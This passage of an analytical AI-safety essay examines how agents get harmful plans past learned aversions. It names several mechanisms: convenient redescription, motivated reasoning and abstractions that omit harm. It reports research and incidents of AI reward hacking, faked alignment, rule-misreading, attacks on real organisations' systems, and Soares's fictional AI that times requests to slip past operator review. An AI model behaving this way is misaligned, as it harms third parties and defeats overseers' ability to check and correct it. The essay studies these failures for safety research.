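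The amount of training data also affects how much selection a reward model can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by repeating the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

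They found that the highest gain in gold score, at the best value of *n*, grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that rule exactly, multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40%. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

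Aouad and colleagues derive their rule from a model in which the answers' true values are independent and normally distributed, and the selector learns about them only through comparisons. This is close to the setting of the optimizer's curse. In their theory, the safe amount of selection grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and selection beyond that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. One proposal for limiting that risk is *pessimistic scoring*, which marks down unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n.

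A reward model, like an aversion, learns from a limited set of examples and then scores many candidates outside that set. Two differences make the experiments' numbers hard to transfer to aversions. First, a reward model measures general quality, and a fall in quality is usually a mild failure spread over many answers, whereas an aversion may face a single plan that is excellent except that it destroys records. Second, a reward model is a separate network that reads finished text, whereas an aversion inside an agent responds to thoughts produced by the agent's own world model, so it may draw on much more knowledge about what a plan involves. The experiments show that blind selection can defeat a learned evaluator, but they don't establish an aversion's miss rate.

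### Planners that exploit their own world models

Robotics is a closer parallel in one respect, because the candidates are plans. Many recent systems learn a world model from recorded video and actions. To reach a goal, the planner looks for a sequence of movements whose predicted result resembles the goal. It can propose any movements, including ones that were not in the world model's training data.

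*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains what goes wrong when a planner repeatedly adjusts its actions to raise their predicted score. Nothing keeps the actions close to the recorded behaviour, so they drift into situations where the world model predicts poorly. Small errors then accumulate as the model predicts one step after another. Adjusting actions this way follows the score more directly than random sampling does, but it is still blind selection, because the planner does not represent the difference between a good plan and an error.

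*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often planners end up with plans that succeed only in the world model's predictions. It tested two common search methods that sample action sequences and concentrate on the ones that score well. In three cases, the share of such plans was 52%, 16% and 7%. Limiting the range of actions the planner could propose lowered the first share to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%.

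High average accuracy does not rule this out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model can have low prediction error and still rank two courses of action in the wrong order. The average covers all the situations in the test data, but the planner selects only the few that score best.

Not every planner exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that predicted and actual returns were close on a task in which a simulated two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this is because their planner looks only a short way ahead and replans after every step, so it can correct a bad prediction before it does much damage. The evidence is limited to one simple task, and replanning only helps if mistakes can be reversed, so it wouldn't help once a planner had deleted records that can't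 be restored.

An inaccurate world model can also defeat an aversion by leaving the harm out of the predicted outcome. When a robot exploits an error in its world model, it usually fails at its own task, and someone notices. But when the server agent's world model fails to predict the loss of the records, the disk still has room and the billing run still finishes. The planner achieves its goal, and nothing prompts a correction until the accounts department looks for the logs. We might therefore expect errors that hide harms to last longer than errors that spoil the task.

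### Planners that consider only a few plans

Most of this arithmetic is alarming only when *k* is large, and Alex Turner doubts that it is large for realistic planners. He says he usually considers at most three plans himself. Most of the selection happens earlier, through the habits of thought that bring those few plans to mind. If he is choosing between three research directions and is grumpy when he considers the second, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

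The formulas partly support this view. With three independent descriptions and a 1% miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is about 3%, and the overrating under Smith and Winkler's formula is 0.85 standard deviations instead of 3.2. The few candidates also come from a learned distribution, so they mostly resemble plans that have come up before, and the evaluator is more likely to be accurate on those. A *quantilizer*, a proposed agent that picks at random from the better candidates in such a distribution, relies on the same idea.

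Some AI systems already plan in roughly this way. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot that uses a network, trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements, to propose several action sequences. A world model predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the best sequence before it looks again. *CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models work better for evaluating proposed plans than as targets for optimisation, and reports better control with the learned dynamics unchanged.

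Even with a low *k* for each decision, the chance of a miss can add up over many decisions. If its errors are independent, an agent that considers three descriptions on each of 100 occasions when harm would serve its goals has a 95% chance of at least one miss. Another participant in the discussion of Turner's argument argued that people consider few plans at a time, yet regularly talk themselves into destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas as often as a society does.

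Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Turner that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because those plans aren't random. A useful agent's plans must be strongly selected in some way, or they wouldn't work. If little of that selection happens while the agent plans, most of it happened during the training that taught the agent which plans to think of, so safety depends on what that training selected for.

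Suppose the server agent's developers train it on thousands of tasks and reward it for finishing them. Early in training, it sometimes thinks of deleting the logs and rejects the idea, and sometimes thinks of setting the retention period to zero and goes ahead. The second idea leads to a finished task, so training strengthens it. Eventually, it is the first idea the agent has whenever a disk is full. The agent now considers only one plan, but training found that plan through a long search, so the 1% miss rate that the developers measured on ordinary descriptions no longer applies to it.

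Something like this has happened in robotics. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner called RP1 by having it practise inside a fixed world model. One of the world models wrongly predicted that a cube would attach itself to the robot's arm even when the gripper missed it, and the planner learned to propose plans that exploited this error. The researchers then ran the planner for real, used its failures to correct the world models, and retrained it. This removed much of the exploit from the planner's proposals, and success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

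Turner found Shah's argument too vague. He thinks that talk of selection distracts from the question of what training builds inside an agent, and that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster. Shah answered that the wrong values may be what steers the agent's planning. His example is an agent that is supposed to make diamonds. If its trainers reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, the agent may learn to favour plans that produce pictures.

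Shah's reply doesn't show that a planner with few candidates is as dangerous as one with thousands. The selection a generator has been through depends on how it learned its plans. If it learned by imitating careful people, Turner's three plans are probably mostly harmless, but if it learned by trial and error against the same aversion that is meant to restrain it, the agent's first idea may already be a harmful plan that the aversion misses. Developers could test for the difference by comparing how often the aversion misses harmful plans written by people with how often it misses harmful plans proposed by the trained planner.

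## Rewording a plan so that it no longer looks forbidden

A student who is late for an exam sees a classmate's unlocked bicycle. She would immediately reject the idea of stealing it, but she may tell herself that she is borrowing it, that she is saving her school year, or that the owner would have said yes. In each case she takes the bicycle and the owner has to walk home. The example comes from the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, a questionnaire for young people that asks whether taking a bicycle without permission is just "borrowing it".

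Her three excuses change different parts of the description, and the agent that needs to clear space on a server could change the same parts:

| What changes | The bicycle | Deleting the audit logs |
|---|---|---|
| The label | "Borrowing", not "stealing" | "Setting the retention period to zero days", not "destroying records" |
| The stated purpose | Getting to the exam | Protecting the midnight billing run |
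| The assumed permission | The owner would have agreed | The company asked for free space, so it has approved the deletion |

A new label can hide the harm completely, so an aversion tied to the concept of destroying data never activates. Adding a purpose or a permission usually leaves the harm visible but seems to excuse it. The aversion then activates only weakly, because the agent has learned that similar acts are fine when there is a good reason for them or the owner has agreed.

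Plans justified by a purpose or a permission are often fine. Surgeons cut people open to cure them, with their consent, and an aversion to cutting people that ignored purpose and consent would rule out surgery. So developers can't solve the problem by training an agent to ignore purposes and permissions. They need an aversion that yields to real permission but not to imagined permission, and the two may look identical in the agent's description of its plan.

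### Anscombe's objection to Kant

Moral philosophers met this problem long before anyone built a planning agent. Immanuel Kant proposed that before acting, a person should state the principle he is acting on, which Kant called his maxim, and ask whether he could will that everyone act on it. The maxim "I will make false promises whenever I need money" fails because nobody would believe a promise if everyone acted on it.

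In 1958 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Kant's test, which asks whether you could will that everyone act on your maxim, is useless until someone settles what counts as a relevant description of the action. She thought Kant's views on lying were so strict that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything else. A man who misleads a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding could describe his plan as "lying to a murderer to save a life" and happily will that everyone do the same. But a selfish liar could also pass the test by adding details until his maxim covers almost nobody else, as in "lying to a red-haired creditor on a Tuesday".

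Kant's defenders often reply that a maxim has to be the principle the person acts on. If a man would have lied to his creditor on any day of the week, the day has no place in his maxim. Likewise, if an agent would have deleted the logs even when no billing run was due, protecting the billing run wasn't its reason for deleting them.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, argued instead that people come to the test already knowing, from their moral upbringing, which features of a situation a description has to include. That seems right about people, but an agent would still have to learn which features it may not leave out, and an aversion that works only on finished descriptions can't supply that knowledge.

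### How people use a kinder description

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people ordinarily don't do harm until they have justified it to themselves. He used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways they suspend their own standards without giving them up. Several of these redescribe the harm. In moral justification, a person presents it as serving a worthy purpose. In euphemistic labelling, they give it a harmless name, and in advantageous comparison they compare it with something worse. Bandura's list also includes ignoring the consequences, which removes detail from the plan and doesn't require rewording it.

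He cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, who gave people an opportunity to assault another person. The participants behaved much more aggressively when the experimenters gave the assault a sanitised label than when they called it aggression. However, participants could also infer from the label what the experimenters would tolerate. The result shows that a euphemism can weaken restraint, but not that people look for one, since the participants didn't choose the label themselves.

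Bandura and his colleagues measured this tendency with a questionnaire in a 1996 study. Its items covered eight mechanisms, from euphemisms to blaming the victim, and a single factor could account for the answers to all of them. People who scored high on it were more aggressive and less troubled by guilt. This fits the theory, but being aggressive could also lead people to accept these justifications. A boy who has already hit a classmate has a good reason to agree that hitting annoying classmates teaches them a lesson.

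A die-rolling experiment by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues (2011) comes closer to showing how an excuse affects a choice. Participants rolled a die under a cup so that only they could see it, and they earned more money for reporting a higher number. Everyone was supposed to report their first roll. Some participants rolled only once, while others rolled again before reporting, supposedly to check that the die was fair. The extra rolls didn't change what anyone was owed, and nobody could be caught lying in either case.

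The people who had rolled several times nevertheless reported higher numbers. Their reports looked roughly as if everyone had picked the best of three rolls, which would average almost 5, compared with 3.5 for honest reports. Claiming a six after first rolling a two is a lie in both groups, but someone who then rolled a six can think of it as reporting a number he really rolled. Each extra roll gave participants another number they could report in this way, much as each new description of a harmful plan gives the planner another chance to get it past an aversion.

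Later work supports only part of this research. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) found that participants lied just as much when they watched the irrelevant rolls as when they made them. Shalvi's group had also claimed in a follow-up that people with no time to think will lie even without such an excuse, but two preregistered replications by Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) failed to find that effect. Those replications tested time pressure, so they don't count directly against the effect of the extra rolls, though they are still a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment in this area.

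### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

A language model that plans can use its own moral judgment to help evaluate its plans. If that judgment depends on how the question is worded, some harmful plans will pass by chance.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against a cost-benefit calculation. The models were more altruistic than the people. They also had a stronger *omission bias*, usually endorsing inaction over action.

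In a preregistered second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias and an odder one. Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could change their advice even though the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the bias appeared across different models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma.

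In the server example, a model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I delete the audit logs?" and "Should I keep the audit logs?" The second "no" amounts to approving the deletion. Omission bias could also let the plan through, since the agent could describe the same change of settings as letting old files expire.

Neither bias favours harmful plans as such. A tendency to answer "no" blocks a good plan as readily as it lets a bad one through, and nothing in these results suggests that the errors came from aiming at a particular verdict. Blind selection exploits errors like these. It is hard to judge how large the risk is for agents, because the models were advising on someone else's dilemma or predicting what a person would do. Models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so anyone who tests an agent for wording effects should first measure how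 much its verdicts vary when the wording stays the same.

### When training favours an answer the rules forbid

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already wants, by stressing the considerations in its favour and playing down the rest. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how it develops by training a language model to prefer certain answers, then giving it written principles that called for the opposite.

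The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. In one setting, the researchers rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the riskier option, the safer option, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed payoff. They scored the answers and required a certain format, but didn't reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. During training, they also tested the model on new questions and added a "constitution" to the prompt, with principles that opposed the rewarded behaviour. The model had to work through these principles before it answered.

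As training went on, the models followed the constitution less often. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose in all five settings. One of the researchers rated 50 samples by hand and came within a point of Gemini's rating on 46 of them.

The models reinterpreted the principles, or found a purpose that made the forbidden answer look like a way of obeying them. One model decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society, because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to action against racism. Another chose an immediate reward even though its constitution favoured long-term benefit. It gave a strained reading of a principle about helpfulness and played down the later reward, saying it might not need the reward in a year.

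The researchers then checked whether such reasoning could mislead a reader. They used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as a monitor and asked it whether each answer followed the constitution. The reasoning misled the monitor in a growing number of cases, where it caught a violation when shown only the answer but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. Gemini was much harder to mislead, making this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 examples at any stage.

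The setup made rationalisation easy. In most settings, the prompt asked the model what it believed the correct response was before taking it through the principles, which encourages it to defend a view it has already stated. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models to follow the constitution strictly, compliance improved, but in most settings it still fell during training. They also ran each experiment only once. All the training data in a run went against the later rule, which they point out is unlikely with a real developer, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the data went against it.

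Without such training, models may not reason this way at all. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran four experiments on political motivated reasoning with language models that had no assigned persona, and the models didn't appear to reproduce the human pattern. People who read about a policy may have a side to defend, but a model with no persona may have no conclusion it is trying to reach. This is compatible with Howe and Carroll's result, because their training gave their models such a conclusion.

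Stronger models have bent rules in a similar way. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, described an attempt to train two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against covert action. After the training, covert actions became far rarer, falling from 13% of tests to 0.4% for o3, and the models often cited the rules in their reasoning. But in some of the remaining failures, a model misquoted or misread a rule so that it seemed to allow what the model was doing.

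### Permission during training

When developers permit an agent to do something, they can change what it learns from doing it. Researchers at Anthropic reported a case of this in November 2025 in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a model about some *reward hacks*, which are tricks that earn the reward without doing the task, such as making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. They then trained the model on real coding tasks where those tricks worked.

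The model learned to hack and also started to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. For example, it sabotaged work on AI safety and pretended to share its developers' aims. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that described hacking as acceptable, a technique known as *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

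The model behaved much the same on the coding tasks in both cases, so the difference must come from how the prompt framed that behaviour. Plausibly, an unauthorised hack strengthens a general tendency to break rules when doing so is rewarded, while an authorised one strengthens a tendency to do what the prompt allows. This would fit shard theory's idea that reinforcement strengthens the thoughts around an action as well as the action itself.

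The developers had actually given this permission, but an agent could also invent its own during training. It might think, "These tests are broken, so nobody will mind if I skip them," and then earn a reward for skipping them. By the same reasoning, training would strengthen the habit of assuming that nobody will mind. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this, but it gives developers a reason to check the excuses in rewarded transcripts as well as the actions.

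Inoculation may also help less than it appears to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave the broad misbehaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. If that happened here, a model could do well on ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled its training prompts.

### How agents described their own actions in 2026

Two reports from the summer of 2026 contain the reasoning of capable agents that did real damage during security tests, so readers can compare what the agents did with how they described their actions to themselves.

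Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error they did have access, and they attacked the systems of three real organisations. The three models involved interpreted the situation differently:

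- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real system. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it didn't recognise the authorities behind the site's security certificates and because the system clock showed the year 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. It never reconsidered, and it took later activity by outside systems to be scripted.
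- An unreleased research model assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. When it found that one of them had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic attributes most of this to a false belief, which its own prompt partly caused. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reading is reasonable, but it is also the more comfortable one for Anthropic, which trained the models.

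The agents in the other report understood their actions more accurately. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how a security benchmark would score them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' reasoning for the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They ran classifiers over 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that the agents often knew their conduct was unintended. They saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task.

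One agent acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", then decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another wondered whether a step was ethical. Such doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior much, but one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

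A different agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto prevented some harm, but the other agents had no authority to approve the email. If they had consented, the first agent could have described the email as authorised.

AI systems did most of the reading for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and Wijk and colleagues warn that these systems often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. A reader quotes an example in the online discussion, in which a reviewing model suggested that, because the other agents had approved one agent's deceptive act, an earlier review had made it sound too serious. The assumed permission thus influenced a model that was meant to check the agent's conduct.

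### Mistake, convenient description or outweighed aversion

When an agent reasons strangely and then does something harmful, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have had a *false belief* about its situation and honestly described what it believed. It may have adopted a *convenient redescription* because that description let the plan past its aversion. Or it may have described the plan accurately and had an *outweighed aversion*, which was triggered but was weaker than other considerations.

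Better information corrects a false belief but does little about an aversion that is too weak. Strengthening the aversion may not stop an agent from redescribing a plan in a convenient way, because it also gives the agent more to gain from avoiding the plain description.

The server example shows how the last two cases diverge as the incentive grows. As before, archiving is worth 6, and the aversion to deletion is 15 under the plain description and 1 under the convenient one, but the task value of deletion is now V instead of 10. The planner prefers deletion to archiving only if V exceeds 21 under the plain description (V − 15 > 6), but under the convenient one V only has to exceed 7 (V − 1 > 6).

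Between 7 and 21, the agent deletes the logs only if it uses the convenient description. A developer could stop it by ruling out that description, perhaps by adding "a retention change that removes records counts as deletion" to the agent's instructions. Above 21, the agent would delete the logs even if it called the plan destruction. It might still use the convenient description, but ruling that out would no longer prevent the deletion.

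This suggests some tests:

| Test | False belief | Convenient redescription | Outweighed aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the reward and keep the evidence the same | The description becomes no more common | The description becomes more common | The description stays accurate, but more agents go ahead |
| Give the agent clear evidence that the harm is real | It stops | It tends to find another excuse | It continues |
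| Show the same evidence to a copy with nothing to gain | The copy makes the same mistake | The copy describes the plan accurately | The copy describes the plan accurately |

None of these tests is conclusive. An agent may search longer when more is at stake, and a longer search turns up more descriptions. If the agent used convenient descriptions more often as the reward rose, that would therefore show that the incentive favours them, but not that the agent deliberately looked for them. A false belief can also be convenient, and Howe and Carroll stress that motivated reasoning needn't be insincere, because a model can write down its reasoning faithfully even when that reasoning is biased towards a conclusion.

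Their own experiment passes a version of the incentive test, since the reasoning became more motivated as training strengthened the pull towards the forbidden answer. Models trained in opposite directions also misinterpreted their rules in opposite directions, which would be hard to explain if training had simply made them worse at understanding rules. It is less clear whether the models needed these excuses to give the forbidden answer. A model may have already settled on its answer and justified it only because the prompt asked it to discuss the principles. Researchers could test this by removing the excuse from the reasoning, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether its answer changes.

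Of the 2026 cases, Anthropic's research model is the clearest example of acting on a false belief, because it stopped when the evidence changed. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had their aversion outweighed, if they had a relevant one at all, since they knew that the attack was out of scope and some hesitated. But "peers doing it" sounds partly like an excuse, and it may have weakened the aversion as well as adding a reason to attack.

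Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It had good reason to expect a simulation, because it had been told it was in one. But it returned to that belief just after recognising that its plan would otherwise be wrong, and it relied on poor evidence. If it would have drawn the same conclusion from the same certificates while planning something harmless, it was probably just mistaken. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, so when it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, it assumed it had permission. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

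METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious incidents of this kind and how training produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reading transcripts can suggest an answer, but the tests in the table require investigators to rerun the model from the same point with a different reward or different evidence. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do that for the model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

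## Planning in an abstraction that leaves out the harm

An agent can get a harmful plan past its aversions without a euphemism if its model of the problem leaves out the harm. No planner can track every detail, so each works with an *abstraction*, a simplified representation that drops details and so treats different situations as the same. A traveller comparing two trains may reduce each to a departure time, an arrival time and a price. Similarly, if the server agent represents the disk only as a number of free gigabytes, it predicts the same outcome from archiving the audit logs as from deleting them, and nothing in that prediction triggers an aversion to destroying records.

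### The laboratory story

*Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), a story by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known account of this problem. In it, an AI is designing a microbe with a diamond-like shell and sends lists of experiments to a human-run laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so it has learned to suppress any thought that looks like the start of a deception.

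1. One list grows longer than any the AI has sent before. The AI checks it with a method that training has recently rewarded, which is to simplify a plan in various ways and look for flaws in the simplified versions.
2. The check turns up a pattern. Long lists have led to delays at the laboratory, and the delays grow faster than the lists do. The AI extrapolates and estimates a more than 1% chance that this list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
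3. The delays actually occur because the operators read long lists before deciding whether to discard them. The AI has no memory of discarded lists, because its developers left them out to keep it from learning to resist interruption. It also doesn't think about operator review, because it has learned to suppress such thoughts as precursors of deception.
4. It can still think about delays. It works out that unusual instructions cause longer ones, and that delays correlate with the style of the operators' questions that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, so the aversion suppresses them and the reasoning stalls.
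5. A monitoring process notices the stall and restarts the reasoning, which stalls again. The process then tries a related method that has worked on other problems, and translates this one into an abstract format. The laboratory becomes a graph, a network of points joined by weighted lines, with a goal to reach. The operators are points in the graph, and the weights represent how carefully each of them tends to check the AI's messages.
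6. A brute-force search of the graph finds a solution. The AI should wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests before the long list.

This gets the list past the operators' review, although no step looked deceptive. The AI had used each method before on honest tasks. Its aversion to deception had never applied to graphs, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games and network routing, where going around an obstacle is often right.

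Soares concludes more generally that when an abstract way to get the benefits of deception becomes available, trained compunctions "can fail to bind to the abstractly-represented plan". He thinks it is a mistake to treat deceptiveness as a simple property of thoughts. In the story, avoiding review really would help the AI reach its immediate goal. This is a fact about the AI's situation, and an agent that is good at exploiting useful facts can arrive at it in many ways, but the aversion blocks only those that resemble what training penalised.

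In the laboratory, the AI's graph includes the operators and their checking habits, so anyone who knew what the points and weights stood for could tell that the solution avoids review. The aversion fails because it doesn't detect harm in this format, which was one of Ruthenis's conditions. But the server agent's count of free gigabytes contains no information about records, so no aversion could detect the harm from it. Training on graphs might help the laboratory AI, but the server agent needs a more detailed model.

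### Why developers can't simply penalise abstraction

Training an agent to avoid explicit thoughts of deceiving its operators does little harm to its performance on ordinary tasks. But the agent would become much worse at hard problems if it were trained not to reframe them or solve simplified versions first, because it relies heavily on these habits.

Soares doubts that developers would get the chance to catch the dangerous use of such a habit while the habit is still weak. It can develop gradually over thousands of problems that have nothing to do with deception, and it may be fully formed by the time the agent first uses it to deceive someone.

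He concludes that good behaviour in less capable systems is weak evidence about more capable ones. He points out that people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians standing in a line may still be willing to drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands. A bombing plan consists mostly of targets and coordinates, and the victims may appear in it only as an estimated number.

Soares sees at least two solutions. Developers could build an AI that really wouldn't achieve its goals better by deceiving them, so that however thoroughly it considered deception, it would always conclude that it shouldn't deceive them. Or they could make sure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that leads it to discover and exploit the usefulness of deception. He doesn't think the second approach is impossible, but he thinks it requires a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than penalising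 visible deception does.

### When one score has to fit a whole class

The case in which the harm is missing from the model can be stated exactly. Let *s* be a detailed state of the world, and let h(s) be the harm in it. An abstraction φ assigns each state to a class, φ(s). An aversion that reads only classes has to respond in the same way to every state in a class, so it can be accurate only if

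φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies h(s₁) = h(s₂)

Every state in a class has to have the same harm. If one state has a harm of 0 and another has a harm of 15, any single response to the class will be wrong by at least 7.5 for one of them.

Whether an abstraction meets this condition depends on what it was designed or trained to preserve. Reinforcement learning researchers usually want to preserve reward. They describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states, and they merge states to make the task small enough to solve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the existing ways of merging states into one framework, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of abstraction from that framework.

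The strictest type of abstraction allows two states to share a class only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability. A planner can then find the plan with the highest reward without looking at the detailed states. But this test doesn't account for harm unless the reward already includes it.

Suppose an agent runs an experiment for an operator. Its state records whether it has obtained the result and whether it has told the operator what it did. Obtaining the result adds 10 to the reward, and telling the operator reduces the reward by 1 because it takes time. Obtaining the result without telling the operator does a harm of 15, which the reward doesn't include.

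| | Operator informed | Operator not informed |
|---|---|---|
| **Result obtained** | Reward 10, harm 0 | Reward 10, harm 15 |
| **No result** | Reward 0, harm 0 | Reward 0, harm 0 |

If informing the operator doesn't affect the agent's later rewards, the strictest test allows the abstraction to leave out whether the operator was informed. Each row then becomes a single class. Harm varies within the "result" class but not within the "no result" class.

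With all four states, the agent scores 10 − 1 = 9 if it informs the operator and 10 − 15 = −5 if it doesn't, so it informs the operator. In the abstraction, both plans end in the "result" class, so the aversion subtracts the same amount *a* from each. Informing the operator then scores 9 − *a* and keeping quiet scores 10 − *a*, so a competent planner keeps quiet whatever the value of *a*.

A stronger aversion doesn't help. If the agent learned *a* as the average harm in training cases where it obtained the result, and it informed the operator in 95% of them, then *a* is 0.75 and keeping quiet scores 9.25. If developers raise *a* above 10, the agent stops running experiments, including those it would have reported honestly. Scoring the class by its worst member would have the same effect, because *a* would then be 15.

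The assumption that informing the operator doesn't affect later rewards will often be false, because an operator might refuse permission or shut the agent down after finding out. An abstraction that preserves reward must then include whether the operator has been informed, but this doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. In Soares's laboratory, operator review delays the task, and the AI's graph represents it in some detail as an obstacle. A planner that simplifies for reward alone can therefore drop harms that don't affect its task while still representing the safeguards that obstruct it.

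Many practical methods also merge states whose values are only similar, which loses a little reward but makes the problem much smaller. States with similar rewards can differ greatly in harm, so these methods can leave out a harm even when it has some effect on the task.

The obvious remedy is to require the abstraction to preserve information about harm, so that it never merges states with different amounts of harm. Developers would then need to measure harm in the detailed states, at least during training. If they could do that reliably for every state, they would have much less need for a learned aversion.

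### How people choose what to leave out

People also plan with simplified models. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that they choose such a model, which the researchers call a *construal*, by weighing its usefulness against its complexity. The value of a construal *c* is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U measures how well that plan works in the real task, and C is the number of cause-and-effect relationships the construal includes. For example, someone planning to move a coffee table might use a construal that includes the table but not the couch behind her. Her plan works in the construal, but in the real living room she backs into the couch, which lowers U.

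The researchers tested this by having participants move a dot to a goal through mazes on a computer screen. Each maze had the same black walls in the middle and a new arrangement of blue obstacles. The theory predicts that people will represent the obstacles that matter to their plan and largely ignore the rest. A companion article, also called *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, counts an obstacle as relevant if removing it would change the best route.

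In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. The researchers also split the 84 obstacles into two groups by the model's predictions, and again by average awareness. The two splits matched much better than chance (effect size *w* = 0.52).

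Awareness ratings depend on people's ability to report their own thoughts, so the researchers also tested memory in another experiment. The obstacles disappeared as soon as the participant began to move. Afterwards, participants saw two possible obstacles and had to choose the one that had been in the maze. Some of the relevant obstacles were far from the best route, so that the effect of relevance could be separated from that of closeness to the path.

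The researchers used two control groups to test whether people remembered these obstacles for reasons unrelated to planning. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but did an unrelated task. Another group of 80 followed "breadcrumbs" along the route an earlier participant had taken, so they made the same movements without planning them. The construal model still helped to predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups' responses.

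In another version, participants had to hover the mouse over each obstacle to reveal it. The model predicted which obstacles they hovered over and for how long.

A more detailed version of the model, in which people can revise their construal as they plan, explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in recall accuracy. It explained 53% of the variation in awareness in the first experiment, and 30% of the variation in how long people hovered over obstacles in the same mazes. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged over participants and chose the model's parameters to fit the data. But the model also did well in a combined analysis with ten other explanations, including an obstacle's distance from the route. Removing the model from that analysis caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit on all nine measures.

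This is good evidence that people leave out things they can plainly see when those things wouldn't change their plan. It isn't evidence of moral evasion, because nothing in the mazes was harmful and participants gained only a simpler problem by ignoring an obstacle. Ho and colleagues also don't claim to know how people find a good construal.

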